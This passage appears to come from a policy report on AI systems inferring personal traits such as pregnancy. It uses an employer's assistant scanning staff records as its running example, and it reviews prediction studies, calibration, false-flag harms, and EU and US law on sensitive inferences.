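Some outcomes were much more predictable. Predictions reached 0.53 for household income, 0.63 for whether the child's main carer was married to the other parent, and 0.62 for height. Skill for height was unusually high, at 0.29, but a model that used only the child's sex and height percentile at age nine did about as well. The size of a gain therefore depends on how good a method the researcher chooses for comparison, as it did when Ko and colleagues compared AI agents with the older method on Netflix ratings.

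*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch competition that is closer to the employer's case, in which 147 researchers tried to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. The best model using population registers, which covered about six million people, identified 64 per cent of those who had a child. Of the people it predicted would have a child, 55 per cent did, against a base rate of 15 per cent. A language model fine-tuned on life histories did slightly worse than a conventional method.

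Survey data worked better, mainly because the survey asked people whether they wanted children. The best survey model had an F1 score of 0.76, and a model that used only people's stated intentions scored 0.64. Part of the gap between the survey and register scores came from a difference in base rates. In the survey sample, 22 per cent of people had a child, and when Sivak and colleagues matched the two rates, the survey model's score fell to 0.63, close to the register model's 0.59. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* raises the same problem with Fragile Families, where scores are hard to compare because 21 per cent of families experienced a lay-off but only 6 per cent an eviction. An assessor should be wary of ranking traits by score when some are far more common than others.

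All this is strong evidence against confident claims about people's futures, but it is less reassuring about inferring facts that already exist. Chance limits any forecast of a birth. Sivak and colleagues simulated conception and miscarriage and estimated that even a model with perfect knowledge of people's age, relationships and intentions would score between 0.88 and 0.96 on the register data. An employee who is already pregnant has had scans, moved meetings and turned down trips, and these leave traces that no register or childhood survey contains. The Dutch researchers also had no access to medical records, whereas the assistant can see a taxi receipt from a hospital. A message in which someone mentions trying for a baby would also give the assistant the information that made the survey so useful.

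Cantrell and colleagues used standard machine learning and leave open how well newer approaches would do. The Dutch teams built their models in 2024. These results therefore cannot rule out larger gains from the models of late 2026.

### Cost per person

How many people someone will examine depends on the time and money each check takes. If a personnel officer needed an hour to read each employee's records, checking all 10,000 employees would take nearly six years of full-time work, and no employer would do that to find out who was pregnant. If the assistant did it for ten cents a person, checking everyone would cost $1,000, and the employer could repeat it every month.

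Running the system repeatedly can also increase the number of people wrongly flagged. With a 5 per cent error rate, one run wrongly flags 490 people. If the system wrongly flags the same people every month, the total stays at 490. If the errors fell at random, about 4,500 people would have been wrongly flagged at least once by the end of a year. The actual total would be somewhere in between, and only a repeated test can show where.

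An assessor should give the cost per correct result as well as the cost per attempt. For Lermen and colleagues' agent, each correct name cost at most about $6. If only one target in ten were findable, each correct name would cost $15 to $60, plus the work of separating 67 correct names from 74 wrong ones. That might deter a fraudster looking for easy victims, but probably not a government looking for a dissident.

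### Calibration

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the employees it calls "90 per cent likely" to be pregnant, nine in ten should be. If the assistant attached that figure to each of its 670 names, its average confidence would exceed its actual success rate by 63 percentage points. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, call this difference the calibration gap. They also use the Brier score, which is the average of

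(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and confident mistakes are expensive: a wrong answer given with 90 per cent confidence adds 0.81, but one given with 30 per cent confidence adds only 0.09.

Language models' reputation for overconfidence no longer fits all of them. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* cites a study of five models that overestimated their chance of being right by 20 to 60 per cent. On ffrench-Constant and colleagues' 200 multiple-choice questions, however, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103 (lower is better), slightly ahead of a human volunteer at 0.105. Five of the 15 models still did worse than the 0.1875 they would have got by guessing at random and reporting their confidence accurately. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models.

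None of those questions was about people's traits. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) gave six models three short exam answers on happiness and asked which came from a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The boy had written the most formal answer. Claude Fable 5 matched 94 per cent of the answers correctly with an average confidence of 67 per cent, so it was underconfident. DeepSeek V4 was right 23 per cent of the time, below the one in three expected from guessing, with an average confidence of 88 per cent. When Lee removed the list of ages and asked for an estimate, even Fable 5 came within range of the boy's age only 26 per cent of the time. The three texts were chosen because they defy stereotypes, so the results cannot show how often models make such mistakes, but they do show that a model's confidence is no guide to whether to trust it.

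A system whose confidence is too high overall can still do harm if it ranks the right cases first. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open mathematical conjectures that it expected to have at least an even chance of settling. It was highly overconfident, but it tended to give higher probabilities to the ones it settled. If the assistant's pregnancy scores behaved like that, a manager could ignore the percentages and read only the top of the list. An assessor should therefore report precision for the top of the list, such as the first 50 names, as well as for the whole list.

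### Results by group

The 490 false flags would fall unevenly across the staff. If half of the 10,000 employees are women and the assistant flags only women, it wrongly flags about 10 per cent of the women who are not pregnant, twice the overall rate. The rate could be far higher among women with regular hospital appointments, such as those for fertility treatment or chemotherapy. The assessor should report precision, recall and the rate of false flags separately for any group that the errors seem likely to affect.

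Sapiezynski (2024) reports, from five field tests covering 15 data brokers, that people with higher incomes or in affluent areas were more likely to have a profile and more likely to have an accurate one. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, Neumann and Tucker draw what they call a provocative conclusion, that accurate profiling may be a worry for the rich while inaccuracy may be the bigger problem for people on low incomes. This division is too simple, since an accurate guess about a poor person's debts or illness can also do great damage. Still, a single average would hide both patterns, and fixing one problem can worsen the other, because more data about poorer people would correct some mistakes but also expose those people more.

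### Harm from false inferences

A wrong inference can harm the person it describes, so a system's failure to learn the truth is not necessarily a privacy success. The Record reports that brokers had listed Joshua Lowcock, a marketing executive, as a heavy drinker, a smoker and a keen participant in extreme sports. He is none of these, and he worries that the labels could affect his insurance premiums or his access to services. Acxiom, one of the largest brokers, calls its inferences "informed guesses", and its chief privacy officer told The Record that he is far more worried about errors in health and financial decisions than in advertising.

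Brokers also have little reason to remove a doubtful label. Arielle Garcia, a former privacy officer at an advertising company, told The Record that she had seen the same person listed as both a likely Republican donor and a likely Democratic one. She said this happens because a broker can earn more from someone who appears in more categories.

The stakes are higher when the state acts on an inference. Just Security says a false flag in intelligence work could lead to a refusal of immigration benefits, extra scrutiny at the border, a visit from the police, or a place on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge. It adds that human review may not catch the error because analysts tend to presume that a system's output is correct, and may expect more blame for ignoring a true flag than for acting on a false one. These are predictions rather than documented cases. Managers have a similar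 incentive, since they will have to explain an understaffed team if they overlook a likely absence, but may never be asked why a woman missed out on a project.

People can correct a false inference only if they can find and understand it. For *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (2025), researchers asked brokers for the data they held, as California's privacy law allows. Four brokers returned vague inferences, with several age ranges or contradictory interests, and the researchers also received a stranger's personal details.

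Even if an employee finds out that the assistant has wrongly flagged her as pregnant, the obvious way to explain her monthly hospital visits is to tell her manager what they are really for. A false inference about one private fact can force her to reveal another. Many of the 490 people on the original list would face the same problem.

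## Checking what European law already covers

If the employer were in the European Union and its assistant gave a manager a list of 670 supposedly pregnant staff, the employer would have to justify the list under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The GDPR regulates "processing", which covers almost anything an organisation does with personal data, from saving a calendar entry to deleting it. It has no general rule on inference. It covers inferences mainly because courts and regulators have interpreted its terms broadly, and some of those terms depend on what a system can work out.

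### Inferences as personal data

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed an exam and wanted to see his marked script. The court ruled that the examiner's comments were his personal data because they were about his performance and could affect him. By the same reasoning, "probably pregnant" is personal data about the employee it describes, even if it is wrong. The GDPR's term for using software to evaluate people is "profiling", and its examples include predicting their health, movements and performance at work.

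The employer must therefore have a legal basis for the inference, tell staff about it, and take reasonable steps to keep it accurate. It must also use the records only in ways compatible with the purpose for which it collected them. If that purpose was scheduling meetings, finding out who is pregnant is very unlikely to be compatible with it.

The employee's own rights are weaker than they sound. Her right to a copy of her data does not help if the assistant did not save the inference, and correcting an inference is difficult. The judges in Nowak's case remarked that a candidate could not use the right of correction to improve his exam answers. In 2014, the same court let the Dutch authorities withhold the legal analysis behind a decision on a residence permit. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study data law at Oxford, have proposed filling this gap with a separate right to reasonable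 inferences.

Information is personal data only if it relates to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an organisation has to consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. Ten years ago, a company could have argued that nobody would spend days working out who was behind a pseudonymous forum account. That argument is much harder to make now that an agent built by Lermen and colleagues has identified Hacker News users for about $6 each.

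In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an EU banking agency had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The court held that coded data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. A recipient that wants to rely on this ruling has to know whether its own AI systems could identify people from the data, so it would need a test like those described above.

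### The 2014 test for anonymous data

The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, a body made up of the EU's national data protection authorities, published an opinion on how to judge whether data are anonymous. The opinion proposed asking whether someone can still single out one person's records, link two records about the same person or group, or deduce the value of one attribute, "with significant probability", from the values of others. These questions roughly match the tests for identification, linkage and attribute inference.

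The authorities then applied the questions to common techniques.

| Technique | Is singling out still a risk? | Is linkability still a risk? | Is inference still a risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonymisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding noise | Yes | May not be | May not be |
| Substitution | Yes | Yes | May not be |
| Aggregation or k-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| l-diversity | No | Yes | May not be |
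| Differential privacy | May not be | May not be | May not be |

K-anonymity means that everyone in a table shares their identifying details with at least k − 1 others. If ten men of the same age in the same district are indistinguishable, nobody can single out one of their records. But if all ten have had a heart attack, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among them learns that he has had one. L-diversity addresses this by requiring each group to contain several different diagnoses.

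The opinion was ahead of its time in treating inference as a separate risk, but "significant probability" is vague. If 2 per cent of staff are pregnant and a table raises the estimate for one woman to 27 per cent, it is unclear whether the table fails the test. Taken literally, the third question would also rule out most useful research, as Dalenius's standard for databases would have. The test makes more sense if, like differential privacy, it covers only what someone learns about a person because that person's record is in the data.

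A table of techniques also goes out of date, since a model from 2026 may be able to infer things from a dataset that could not be inferred in 2014. The authorities anticipated this and told organisations to reassess the risk regularly. Their test does not help the employer much, though, because it is for data that someone wants to treat as anonymous, and the assistant's calendars and messages all have names on them.

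### The stricter rule for sensitive traits

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing special category data unless an exception applies. The full list, quoted in Bird & Bird's *What is in a name?*, covers racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, sex life and sexual orientation. It does not include income, location or employment plans. Pregnancy is not listed by name, but the GDPR's preamble counts a person's "physiological or biomedical state" as health data.

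A company can often process ordinary data on the basis of its "legitimate interests" if they outweigh the interests of the people concerned, but Article 9 has no such exception. The employer could ask for explicit consent, but regulators doubt that staff can freely refuse their employer. Another exception covers duties under employment law. It would let the employer process a request for maternity leave, but probably wouldn't let it predict who will soon make one.

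Three judgments of the Court of Justice have greatly weakened one reply the employer might make, that it holds no health data, only calendars, messages and expense claims.

### A partner's name

Lithuania required the heads of organisations that received public money to declare their private interests, including those of a "spouse, cohabitee or partner". A state ethics commission published most of each declaration online. An applicant known as OT, who ran an environmental organisation with EU funding, challenged a sanction for not filing a declaration. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on the case, C-184/20, in August 2022.

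A partner's name is not sensitive in itself, but anyone who reads that a man's partner is called Tomas can infer something about his sexual orientation. The judges had to decide whether the strict rule covers data that reveal a trait only through "comparison or deduction".

Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" someone's ethnic origin or beliefs, but data "concerning" their health, sex life or sexual orientation. The Advocate General, who advises the court, had observed that "revealing" fits indirect clues well, while "concerning" seems to require a closer link between the data and the sensitive information. That reading would have protected an inferred religion better than an inferred sexual orientation. The court rejected it because the GDPR's definition of health data uses "reveal" and because the regulation is meant to ensure a high level of protection. According to the law firm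 Wiggin, data likely to reveal sensitive information indirectly therefore still get the stronger protection.

The court also said that publishing the data together made the intrusion more serious, because someone could combine them into a detailed picture of a person's private life. The judges thought that Lithuania could have met its aim by publishing the word "partner" and the partner's relevant business interests, without the name that supported the inference.

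### Visits to websites

The second case, C-252/21, began with the German competition authority. SCL's *CJEU rules that a national competition authority can find* (2023) describes how Meta collected data about Facebook users from other websites and apps, linked that data to their accounts and used it for purposes including advertising. Some of the sites were likely to attract people with particular traits, and the German court gave gay dating sites, political parties' websites and health sites as examples.

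In July 2023 the Court of Justice held that such data fall under Article 9 when they can reveal a sensitive trait of the user or someone else. This applies even if the information is wrong or the company did not want it, so a company can break the rule without ever meaning to find out who is gay. If a company collects data in bulk without separating them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition.

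Meta could not automatically rely on the exception that allows the use of data a person has "manifestly made public". The court held that visiting a website does not make these traits public in this sense, and that clicking a "like" button does so only if the user has chosen, with full knowledge, to share the information with an unlimited number of people.

Under this judgment, the 490 employees wrongly flagged as pregnant get the same protection as the 180 who are. Staff also write to each other about illnesses, so a year of messages from 10,000 people certainly contains some health data. If the employer's assistant reads all the messages at once, the strict rule may apply to all of them.

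### Orders from a pharmacy

A German pharmacist sold medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued him, arguing that he should have obtained customers' explicit consent to use their order details because these were health data. Only pharmacies could sell the medicines, but customers did not need a prescription and might have been buying them for someone else.

Given that uncertainty, the Advocate General concluded that the orders supported only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions and so were not health data. The Court of Justice disagreed in October 2024 (case C-21/23). It held that an order is health data because it connects a named person to a medicine, and so to the conditions it treats, even if the medicine is for the customer only "with a certain degree of probability". The court added that if the medicine is for someone else, the order may reveal that person's health instead, for example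 if the parcel goes to their address.

This judgment is the closest to how AI systems infer things, because a model's conclusions about people are nearly always probable rather than certain. The court did not say how probable a conclusion has to be, and it did not exempt weak clues, such as the purchase of a non-prescription painkiller, which reveals little about the buyer.

### Norway's decision on Grindr

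Regulators have begun to apply this reasoning to data that pass through many companies. On 2 October 2026 Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, fined the advertising company Xandr for how it handled Grindr users' data. *Norwegian DPA fines Xandr EUR 8 600 000 for unlawful processing* (2026), a summary published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), describes Grindr as a dating app aimed at gay, bi, trans and queer people. Xandr, now part of Microsoft, took part in the automated auctions that decide which advertisement a user sees.

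The Norwegian authority found that Xandr had processed at least the fact that someone was using Grindr, the phone's advertising ID and its IP address. It held that these were data concerning sexual orientation under Article 9. That made explicit consent the relevant legal basis, and the consent Xandr relied on, which Grindr had collected, was invalid. Xandr argued that it only followed Grindr's instructions. The authority replied that Xandr had made its own decisions about the data and could not pass on its legal duties by contract (Rijo, 2026, *Xandr deleted Grindr records mid-probe, Norway's NOK 92m decision shows*).

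According to a 2021 decision by Datatilsynet, the Norwegian authority, Grindr had earlier made a more basic argument that being a Grindr user does not indicate a person's sexual orientation. This has some merit, since the app's users include people of several orientations, but Norwegian courts did not accept it. Digital Policy Alert's *Borgarting Court of Appeal upheld NOK 65 million fine against Grindr* reports that in October 2025 the appeal court treated sharing the app's identity with advertisers as disclosing data about sexual orientation. Grindr did not appeal further, according to the law firm CMS.

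The Xandr decision is based on the company passing on a fact that supports the conclusion that someone is gay, whether or not it labelled anyone that way. The decision could still change, because Xandr had three weeks to appeal to Norway's Privacy Appeals Board (Chen, 2026, *Norway fined a Microsoft subsidiary $9.6 million*).

Grindr is an easy case, however, because using an app with a specific audience supports the inference almost by itself. The pregnancy inference depends on combining several clues, each of which has many other plausible explanations.

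### Whether everything becomes sensitive

If data are sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive trait from them, it is hard to think of data that are not. A surname may suggest ethnic origin, a lunch order religion, and a newspaper subscription how someone votes. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, wrote that the court interpreted the GDPR "very broadly" in the Lithuanian case, and Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* warned of far-reaching consequences. Stronger AI makes the objection to this broad reading more serious. If a model can infer personality from holiday photos, applying the reading strictly would require explicit consent for more and more ordinary software, and people would soon click "agree" without reading anything.

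One reply is that context limits the rule. Andre Walter, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, took the Lithuanian judgment to mean that organisations have to consider the full context in which they disclose data. A florist that keeps a customer's surname to deliver roses has no realistic use for the customer's ethnic origin. The European authorities reasoned similarly about security cameras in 2019. Under their guidelines, footage of someone in a wheelchair is not automatically special category data, but it becomes so if the operator analyses it to deduce people's health.

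That approach is workable, but it fits poorly with the Meta judgment, in which the company's aim made no difference. An organisation that relies on having no interest in a trait takes a legal risk, particularly if its software infers the trait anyway.

In 2019 the court held that Article 9 applies to search engines, but that they do not have to examine every page in advance and must act only when someone asks them to remove a link. This ruling could help a company whose assistant happens to read one sensitive message, but the judges relied on the particular role of a search engine and may not be as lenient with an employer.

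The best answer to the objection is probably to separate the conclusion from the records behind it. Once the assistant has written "probably pregnant" next to an employee's name, the employer has health data, and it isn't excessive to say so. The hard cases are records from which nobody has yet drawn a conclusion, where a test of inference capability could provide the limit that the judgments lack. The claim that every calendar is a health record looks silly if the assistant detects pregnancy from calendars no better than chance, but is reasonable if it finds 90 per cent of pregnant employees.

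The same calendar could then become sensitive on the day the employer installs a better model, even if no one had added anything to it. A fixed category would leave out the inferences that only newer systems can make, although lawyers may dislike one that changes with each software update.

### The attempt to narrow the rule

The European Commission tried to resolve the matter by changing the text. A draft of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's rules on data, privacy and cybersecurity, leaked in November 2025. It would have limited special categories to data that "directly reveal" a trait. A partner's name, an order for medicine and the employee's calendar would then probably have lost the stronger protection. A written note that she was probably pregnant might still have counted, since it states the trait outright. The change would therefore have mattered most before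 anyone inferred the pregnancy.

The Commission dropped this clause before it published the proposal on 19 November 2025. The published version still narrowed the definition of personal data, so that information would not be personal for an organisation merely because somebody else could identify the person. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the European data protection authorities objected. Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, said the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

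The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. It kept the existing definition of personal data and added rules on pseudonymisation instead. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that the European Data Protection Board would give technical and legal advice on applying such techniques consistently. That advice could update the 2014 opinion in practice, if the board tests pseudonymised data against current models. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but not necessarily to protect people from inference. Germany reportedly complained about rules on cookies and the lack of an impact assessment.

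The Council also backed a new article on AI. As KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains, the article would let organisations rely on legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system. Many AI developers already do this for training, though whether this is legal is disputed. The part about operating a system matters more to the employer, because its assistant reads staff records every day but is not trained on them.

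noyb's *AI* (2026), from an Austrian campaign group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, calls the article a "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make nearly any use of personal data lawful if AI is involved. This goes too far as a description of sensitive inferences. Legitimate interest is a basis for using ordinary data, and special category data need an exception under Article 9 as well. However, White reports that the Council's text would also allow some use of sensitive data for training AI models, with safeguards. For traits outside Article 9, such as income or plans to leave a job, noyb's worry is more convincing. The right to object would remain, but an employee who does not know about an inference is unlikely to object to it.

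None of this is law yet. Rudl expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that. Members of Parliament are divided. *Ranking* (noyb, 2026) grades more than 1,000 of their amendments and finds that those from the European People's Party, the largest group, did most to weaken privacy. The Socialists, the Greens and the Left had positive scores overall. The grades reflect noyb's own views about what helps privacy, but they suggest that a majority for leaving the GDPR alone is far from certain.

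A change that gets less attention could matter more to staff. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used requests for their data to defend their rights at work. An employee who suspects that software has sorted her by a trait has few ways to find out other than requesting her data.

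### Decisions made by software

The GDPR also limits what organisations do with inferences. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. The person can then give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene, unless a law authorises the decision and sets its own safeguards. The rules are stricter if the decision uses special category data.

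If the assistant removed likely absentees from a promotion shortlist without human review, Article 22 would probably apply. More likely, a manager would read the ranking and then choose someone else for the project, so the decision would no longer be "solely" automated, at least formally.

The Court of Justice closed part of this loophole in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA said that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The judges held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. An employee could argue the same about an availability ranking that managers always follow. She would need evidence of how they use it, and she may never learn that the ranking exists.

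Article 22 does not apply to an inference that leads to no decision. If the manager learns about the pregnancy and treats the employee as before, she has still lost control over who knows, but she would have to base any complaint on the other rules. If the manager treats her worse because of the pregnancy, EU equality law forbids this as sex discrimination, regardless of how the manager found out.

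### Inferences banned by the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, addresses inference more directly. Since February 2025 it has prohibited several uses of AI, and some of these bans name particular inferences. A company that breaks one of them can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

One ban covers systems that categorise people by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data are measurements of a person's body or behaviour, such as the shape of a face or the way someone walks. An employer may not, for example, run software over staff photographs to guess who is gay. The ban has exceptions for categorising biometric data in law enforcement and for labelling or filtering lawfully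 acquired biometric datasets, for example to check that a training set includes people of different ethnic origins.

Health is missing from that list. If a company's cameras detected pregnancy from the way employees walked, the GDPR would apply, but this ban would not. The ban leaves out even more by requiring that the inference use biometric data. In Tömekçe and colleagues' tests, models inferred people's traits from the background of a photograph and did not need their faces. A model that infers someone's religion from Reddit comments does not need biometric data either.

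A second ban covers using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education. A school may not use cameras to monitor whether pupils are bored, and an employer may not analyse voices in calls to find out which staff are unhappy. The ban has an exception for medical or safety reasons, but the Commission interprets it narrowly in its guidelines of February 2025, so an employer cannot use it to justify general monitoring of stress. Detecting tiredness in a pilot is allowed even without this exception, because the Act does not treat pain and fatigue as emotions.

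The guidelines limit this ban to biometric data too. It covers software that infers anger from an employee's face or typing rhythm, but not software that infers it from the words of her messages. This distinction is hard to defend from her point of view, because the words may well be better evidence and the employer's AI assistant already has access to them.

Other bans depend on how organisations use an inference. The Act prohibits AI systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime based solely on a profile or an assessment of their personality, although police may use AI to support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime. It also prohibits "social scoring", where an organisation rates people over time by their behaviour or their known, inferred or predicted characteristics, and the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment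 in an unrelated setting. A lawyer could try to apply this ban to an employer that turned months of private clues into an availability score and passed over the people with the lowest scores. It would be much harder to apply to a single answer to a manager's question.

The bans therefore do not cover ordinary use of the employer's assistant. If the employer uses it to help decide promotions or to allocate work based on personal traits, the assistant falls into the Act's "high-risk" class, which requires risk management, documentation and human oversight. These requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the AI part of the omnibus, in force since July, has postponed them.

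## Checking what United States law already covers

If the employer were in the United States, its duties would depend mainly on which state its staff lived in, because the country has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. The federal health privacy rules (HIPAA) bind hospitals, insurers and their contractors, so they protect an employee's scan results but not a taxi receipt from outside the hospital. The Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 prohibits the employer from treating her worse because she is pregnant, but it does not prohibit the employer from inferring that she is pregnant.

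Several states have privacy laws that explicitly cover inferences. The government is subject to different laws, which mostly regulate how it obtains information rather than what it infers from it.

### Inferences in state privacy laws

California's Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, counts an inference as personal information if a business draws it to build a profile of someone's characteristics, behaviour, abilities or preferences. In March 2022 the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, published an opinion on whether a business must include inferences it has generated itself when people ask for their data. He concluded that it must if it drew the inference from a type of information listed in the Act and used the inference to create a profile. A shop that works out a customer's nine-digit postal code to deliver a parcel, for example, has made an inference but hasn't used it to create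 a profile.

Bonta allowed companies to protect trade secrets, which might include the formula behind a score, but a company must justify withholding the score itself. His opinion does not bind the courts, though they usually give such opinions weight.

The Act has fully covered employees since 2023. If a large Californian employer kept a staffing file that listed someone as "probably pregnant", she could demand to see the entry. It would be harder to have the entry erased, because the general right to deletion covers only data that the business collected from her. As in Europe, she would get nothing if the assistant had not saved the inference. Data brokers face a stricter rule. Since August 2026, they have had to act on deletion requests made through a single state website, and those requests also cover inferences.

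Newer California rules come closer to regulating inference capability. Since January 2026, a business has had to assess the risks of using software to infer an employee's health, performance or movements, among other things, from "systematic observation". The rules' examples include cameras and location trackers, so it is unclear whether an assistant that reads everyone's calendar counts as systematic observation. The duty also depends on what the business uses the software for, so an employer that never set out to identify pregnant staff may not realise that its assistant can do so, and may never assess the risks.

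Colorado's rules, in force since 2023, define "sensitive data inferences" as inferences a company uses to indicate someone's ethnic origin, religion, health, sex life, sexual orientation or citizenship. A phone's coordinates are not on the list, but a company needs consent to infer from them that the owner visited a mosque and is therefore Muslim. The rules make a narrow exception for inferences whose purpose would be obvious to the person, if the company deletes them within 24 hours and does not share them. The definition omits political opinions, which European law protects and language models can often infer.

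Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company derives from other kinds of data, including by machine learning. The state Attorney General's guidance uses the example of a retailer that gives shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on what they buy, much as Target did. A company needs consent to collect such data, unless it needs the data to provide something the customer has asked for. It also needs a signed authorisation to sell the data, and customers can sue a company that violates the Act.

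Under the Colorado and Washington laws, ordinary records become sensitive when someone uses them to reach a sensitive conclusion. This avoids one difficulty with the European judgments, since a calendar does not become a health record merely because a new model could detect a pregnancy from it. But the laws give a company little reason to find out what its software could infer before the software infers it. Both laws also exclude people acting as employees, so a shopper in Seattle has more protection against a pregnancy score than an employee has against the employer's assistant.

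### Inferences from public information

All three states exempt publicly available information, which broadly means government records and whatever people have lawfully made available to the general public. Someone's Reddit comments would usually qualify. But under Bonta's opinion, an inference drawn from public information is still personal information if a business uses it to create a profile, whether the business collected the underlying facts, bought them or found them in a public archive.

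The law is less clear in Colorado and Washington, where a company could argue that if the comments are exempt, anything inferred from them should be too. Bonta's reading makes more sense, because an unpublished diagnosis does not become public just because a model can infer it from public information. Otherwise, the exemption would cover more information as models improved.

Even in California, a person can exercise these rights only if the company knows who she is. An article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a woman whose wearable device helps a model identify a high cancer risk in her zip code. Her neighbour might then face extra insurance checks, although he has never used the service and would receive no privacy notice. The same problem arises with pseudonymous accounts. A company that infers the health of 10,000 forum users without learning their names doesn't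 know whom to notify, and it would have to identify them before it could honour their rights.

### The case against Gravy Analytics

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices even where no privacy statute applies. In December 2024, it brought a complaint against Gravy Analytics, a location data broker, and its subsidiary Venntel. Gravy claimed to process more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones. According to the FTC, Gravy drew virtual boundaries around places and events, recorded which phones had been inside, and sold lists of people sorted by traits such as their religion, politics or medical decisions.

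The FTC objected to the sale of sensitive location data and to Gravy's failure to verify that people had consented. It separately charged that selling the sensitive inferences was unfair, which is about as close as federal regulators have come to treating an inference as a wrong in itself. The January 2025 final order restricted the companies' use of sensitive location data and required them to delete old data and the products built on it, unless they obtained consent or removed the identifying details. It made exceptions for national security and law enforcement, which matter because Venntel sold data to government agencies.

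The case is a weak precedent, because the companies settled and no court ruled on the charges. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chair that month, had also rejected the charge about inferences when he was a commissioner. He agreed that the companies should not have sold people's precise locations without consent. But he argued that the law does not restrict how someone may analyse lawfully acquired data, or what they may conclude from it.

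This is close to Mainz's Inference Principle, but the legal test for unfairness gives a reason to doubt it as a reading of the law. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Selling a list of people with a particular illness could meet that test whether the broker copied the diagnoses from a file or inferred them from visits to a clinic.

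### The free speech objection

A law against inferences may also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of speech. The leading case is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies in Vermont sold records of which drugs each doctor prescribed, and drug companies used them to tailor their sales pitches. Vermont banned this unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck the law down six to three, and Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that creating and sharing information is speech. On that view, a rule that prevents the employer's assistant from writing "probably pregnant" bans a statement that may be true.

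Vermont lost largely because it had singled out marketing by drug companies while letting many others use the same records. Kennedy suggested that a broader law, which allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, would have been a different case. California's right to see inferences is easier to defend because it applies to businesses in general and doesn't restrict what they infer. Colorado's rule is more open to challenge because it applies only to inferences on certain subjects.

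Two later decisions also favour regulation. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a Philadelphia law that bars employers from asking job applicants about their past pay. If a city can ban the question, it can presumably also ban employers from using software to infer the answer. In 2021 an Illinois judge refused to dismiss a case against Clearview AI, which had made searchable "faceprints" from photographs on the internet. The judge accepted that this involved speech, but held that the state could still require consent. The photographs were already public, so the case is a fairly good parallel for inference from public posts, although it is only a trial court ruling.

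The objection is probably strongest against a law that would stop someone from publishing a true conclusion drawn from public records. A journalist who works out from property filings that a senator has secretly bought a casino, for example, also infers something about a person. Rules on what an employer may do with a pregnancy score are much less vulnerable to this objection.

### From a warm roof to a phone's location

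The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches by the government, so it would not apply to a private employer. In most cases, courts first ask whether the government carried out a search when it obtained the information. In 1976 and 1979 the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect the privacy of certain records people share with a bank or telephone company. The Court limited that principle in 2018 and 2026, in cases about phone location records. In the 2018 case, it took its treatment of inference from an earlier case about a thermal camera.

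In 1992 federal agents who suspected Danny Kyllo of growing marijuana in his Oregon home pointed a thermal camera at it from a car. The camera showed that the garage roof was unusually hot, which suggested powerful lamps. The government argued that the camera had detected only heat on the outside of the building. Four dissenting justices agreed and said that the agents had merely drawn an inference from that heat. The majority in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) held that using the camera was a search, and rejected what it called the novel idea that "inference insulates a search".

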